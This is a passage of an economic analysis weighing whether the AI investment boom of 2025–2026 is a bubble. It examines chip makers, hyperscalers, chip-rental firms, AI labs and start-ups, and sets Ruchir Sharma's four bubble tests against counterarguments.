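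The clearest signs of mania are outside the United States. South Korea's stock market, dominated by the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, grew from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 trillion in the summer of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. Shares in Kioxia, a Japanese memory-chip maker, at one point cost more than 45 times their price a year earlier.

Surveys come closer to measuring a bubble when it is defined as something people buy in order to resell. Acadian's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* cites a long-running Yale survey in which large majorities of individual investors said, in October 2024, that the market was overvalued and that it would keep rising. Investors gave similar answers in April 2000. That combination is hard to explain in a sound boom, but it is a poor guide to timing, because investors who expected prices to rise in October 2024 were right for the next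 two years.

Fund managers have since become much less enthusiastic about technology shares. Lichtenberg reports that in Bank of America's survey, the percentage of managers who held more technology than the standard index exceeded the percentage who held less by 37 points in October and 12 in November, the largest one-month drop since 2006. One would expect such a drop after a crash, whether or not the earlier prices were sensible.

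Enthusiasm is the least useful sign for telling the two kinds of boom apart, because investors get excited about sound technologies too. Widespread talk of a bubble does not rule one out, since, as Sharma points out, warnings were also common a year before the dot-com crash.

### Layer by layer

Averages for the whole market hide large differences between companies. Wang and Chen examine each layer of the industry separately, and their framework suggests what to look for:

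| Layer | What supports prices | What could make them too high |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Real sales, high margins, shortages | Investors assume that shortages will last |
| Hyperscalers | Existing customers and strong finances | Companies build to defend themselves, at low returns |
| Data centers, including chip rental | Long-term demand and scarce power | Loans outlast the equipment |
| AI labs | Very fast adoption | Heavy computing costs, rivals, opaque deals |
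| Applications | Software that customers build into their work | Customers can easily switch |

Wang and Chen judged in May that chip makers had the strongest case against a bubble. Since then, chip makers' shares have fallen much further than those of the companies that buy the chips. At 12 to 16 times earnings, chip makers' share prices are not high by any usual standard, and their weak point is their profits. Wang and Chen also give a reason to distrust chip makers' order books. During a shortage, a customer who needs 100 chips may order 100 from each of two suppliers and cancel whichever order arrives later. The suppliers together then record orders for 200 chips, half of which disappear once supply catches up.

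For hyperscalers, overbuilding is a bigger danger than a price bubble. Krugman says investors have valued them as future Microsofts when they may be future versions of WorldCom, the telecom company that went bankrupt in 2002. That comparison is too harsh on Microsoft and Alphabet, which would still own very profitable businesses even if AI earned nothing. But their shareholders can lose a lot without a bankruptcy. Oracle is less protected because its profits are smaller and its spending has risen much faster.

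Chip-rental companies are the most fragile. CoreWeave has about $50 billion of debt and is still losing money, and by October its bonds had fallen to prices normally associated with financial distress, according to Preda (2026), in *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI*. At 10% interest, this debt would cost $5 billion a year. The company's long order book should help, but only if customers pay and it can finance the equipment it has promised them. The bond prices show that lenders already doubt this. The shares have fallen too, so they may no longer be overpriced, but their owners could still lose everything.

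The labs' prices today depend most on distant profits. By Bernstein and Cummings' method, Anthropic would need about $519 billion of revenue in 2031 to justify its public offering price, and about $750 billion to justify a price 45% higher. At the higher price, sales would have to grow by about 62% a year for five years instead of 50%. Anthropic's sales have grown far faster than that, but no company has kept up such a pace from a base of $68 billion. The required revenue rose by well over $200 billion within two weeks, without comparable news about the business. The same optimism about OpenAI would be harder to defend because its growth has stalled.

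Applications probably contain the most overpriced companies, but there is the least evidence about them because most are private. Wang and Chen describe many as thin layers on top of other companies' models and easy for customers to replace. Lily Fang, another of the INSEAD professors, also expects the bubble to be mainly in start-ups that have yet to go public. Sharma claims that historically only 2% of companies investing in a new technology have created value. At that rate, a fund that split its money equally among 50 start-ups would expect one success, which would have to return 50 times its cost for the fund to break even. The fund would also have a 36% chance of no successes.

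### Sharma's four tests and the case for optimism

Sharma combines several of these signs into a test with four parts. He applied it to AI in late 2025 and concluded that the boom was a bubble at an advanced stage. Some of his evidence has changed since:

| Test | Sharma's evidence in late 2025 | By the autumn of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Technology shares near a tenfold rise after inflation, as in past bubbles | Forward P/E below its ten-year average, CAPE near 39 |
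| Over-ownership | Record share of household wealth in stocks | Fund managers cut their technology holdings |
| Over-investment | Technology investment above 6% of GDP, more than in 2000 | Capital expenditure up by nearly 80% in a year |
| Over-leverage | Companies did not yet look overindebted | Spending exceeds cash from operations |

His first two tests overlap. If a household has $100,000 in shares and $100,000 in other assets, and the share price doubles, shares go from 50% to 67% of its wealth without the household buying more. Record ownership therefore partly reflects higher prices. The tenfold rule, like other tests based only on price, also does not account for profits.

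Events have strengthened the other two warning signs. Sharma expected the Magnificent Seven's AI spending to pass $660 billion by 2030, but four cloud companies plan to spend more than that in 2026. A year ago, over-leverage was the weakest of Sharma's warning signs and share issuance was the weakest of Lamont's. Both now look worse because the industry needs outside money to keep building.

In his October essay, Sharma adds that government deficits are supporting profits. When a government spends $100 more than it collects in taxes, households, companies and foreigners together receive $100 more from it than they pay, and some of that becomes profit. He attributes more than half of US corporate profits to the deficit. That accounting doesn't show how much profits would fall if the deficit shrank, because households and companies would change their spending too.

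The Irish Times article, which first appeared in the *Financial Times* in 2025, argues that AI is a boom that may turn into a bust but is not a bubble. Investors can honestly overestimate a new technology, or be right about the technology and back the wrong companies, as many did with the internet. Large companies also have a good reason to spend, because AI threatens their existing businesses. The article quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that spending too little was riskier. It calls the share prices of Meta and Alphabet, at 25 to 30 times earnings, "optimistic, but not euphoric".

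The growth that those multiples imply supports this description. But the article counts a price as a bubble only if investors are irrational, which would exclude cases where rational investors pay far too much because of a poor forecast. Its argument about defensive spending is also less reassuring for suppliers. A company that spends to protect an old business can stop once the threat has passed or a rival has clearly won, and chip makers would then lose orders that had seemed secure.

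Sharma believes that rising interest rates eventually end every bubble. Lamont says long-term rates after inflation rose by about one percentage point in 2026, so by Sharma's account the trigger is in place. In October Sharma agreed that CoreWeave's troubles marked the start of the bubble's collapse, but said the collapse could take months or even years. Rates are an unreliable signal, though, because the AI boom began despite the Federal Reserve's steep increases in 2022 and 2023. At that time the industry paid for its chips mostly with its own cash, so higher rates may do more harm now.
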